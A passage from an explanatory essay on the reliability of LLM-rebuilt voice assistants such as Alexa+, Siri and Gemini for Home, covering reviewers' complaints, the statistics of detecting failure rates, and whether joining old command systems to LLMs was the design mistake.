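$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the household gave 2,000 commands and saw no such errors, an error rate of up to 0.15% would still be consistent with that result. At that rate, a million homes giving ten commands a day would see 15,000 errors daily. The true rate may be far lower, but one reviewer's experience is not enough to show that.

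Alexa+ also made false statements about the world and, apparently, about its own functions. According to Futurism, it told a reviewer that a two-day ticket to the Dollywood theme park cost $42 a day, or $84 in total, when the real price was $122. It also said it could not make coffee, although it was connected to a coffee machine. Amazon's Rohit Prasad had said in January 2025 that hallucinations, the false statements LLMs sometimes generate, had to be "close to zero" before release.

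According to 9to5Mac, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose also found Alexa+ better at conversation but too unreliable to recommend, with basic commands failing. In his review, reprinted in The Star as *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025), Roose writes that the old Alexa was mostly for music, timers and the weather, and handled them all well.

Complaints continued in 2026. Forkast reports that Consumer Reports found Alexa+ controls still buggy, and that Pattison Tuohy and a colleague at The Verge found the LLM-based Gemini for Home slower than the Google assistant it replaced. In November a long-time Alexa user in Germany wrote mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* ("I tested Alexa+ and switched it off again in exasperation after a week", 2026). The writer had wanted Alexa for lights, timers, alarms, shopping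 lists and radio, and thought Amazon had spoiled exactly what used to work.

People who give an assistant the same few commands every day notice small changes in reliability. For someone who gives ten commands a day, a drop in the success rate from 99% to 95% means a failure about every two days instead of every ten. The assistant may then seem broken, even though it can now plan a trip.

### What complaints leave out

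Users rarely post about an assistant working correctly, and most don't report failures either. If a forum contains 500 complaints about an assistant with 10 million users, at least one user in 20,000 may have had a problem, but the true rate could be hundreds of times higher. Readers can learn from the complaints that a failure can happen, and sometimes what it looked like, but not how often it happens.

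The complaints also don't show whether the new assistant is worse overall. People who still used the old one every day had learned which phrases worked, much like the trained users in the voice-controlled house. Others had presumably given up because it never understood them. A rebuild can help the second group and still draw complaints mainly from the first, because the phrases they learned may no longer work.

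A fair comparison would put the same commands to both versions many times. Apple still offers both, so anyone with a suitable iPhone could do this. A dozen attempts are enough to expose a command that fails as often as the bathroom fan, but a command that works 95% of the time has a

$$0.95^{12} \approx 54\%$$

chance of passing all twelve. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reliability from 99% to 95%, by the usual standard of statistical significance, a tester would need about 280 attempts with each version. Reviews based on a few weeks of ordinary use can easily miss such a difference or exaggerate it.

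Pattison Tuohy, a careful and experienced reviewer, conducted the Panay interview and the fan test, and took part in the later comparison with Google's assistant. These three articles therefore rest partly on one person's experience and are not independent tests of whether the assistants are reliable.

The executives know much more about the internals, but they also have to sell products and explain delays. Federighi's account of the first Siri architecture is credible partly because he admits a failure. But Apple never released that version, so nobody outside the company can test it or check why it fell short.

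### Whether joining the two systems was the mistake

One possible lesson is to avoid joining an old command system to an LLM at all. Federighi's reported words to staff support this, as does the public interview in which he credited the more uniform second architecture with much higher quality. Panay also rejected keeping the old Alexa beside a new conversational one. Apple had spent months on its first version, so the problem probably went beyond a few bugs.

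But both companies kept deterministic software to carry out requests. Amazon built a layer for calling APIs, and Apple connected its models to an app toolbox. The Big Technology Podcast, in its description of an interview with Panay and Rausch, calls the new Alexa a blend of a deterministic system and generative AI. That seems to contradict Panay's statement that nothing of the classic Alexa remained. Both can be true if Amazon replaced the software that interpreted requests but kept or rebuilt fixed interfaces to the systems that carry them out.

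On this second reading, Apple's particular integration failed, and an LLM still needs fixed interfaces to set a timer or lock a door. The evidence favours this reading, because removing the old command system should have made simple commands more reliable if that system had been the main source of trouble, yet users of both rebuilt assistants complained about those commands. The evidence is not strong, since the complaints don't give rates and some of the failures may come from new software that will improve.

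The older Alexa also shows that deterministic and statistical methods of interpreting speech can work together. Its deterministic recogniser and statistical model identified the same intents and slots, so a skill could handle the result the same way whichever one produced it. Apple's two systems may have had less in common. If so, the mistake was joining systems that did not share a request format or conversation record, not combining rules with a learned component.

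A company could still use the older Alexa's arrangement for a few everyday commands. Software could match "set a timer for ten minutes" exactly and start the timer without waiting for an LLM, leaving other requests, such as the one about the turkey, to the LLM. Both would need access to the timer so that "add five minutes" worked whichever one had started it. This would probably make common commands faster and more predictable, but the company would have to maintain another piece of software. Exact matching would help with the bathroom fan only if the fan's interface also had a way to turn it off after 15 minutes.
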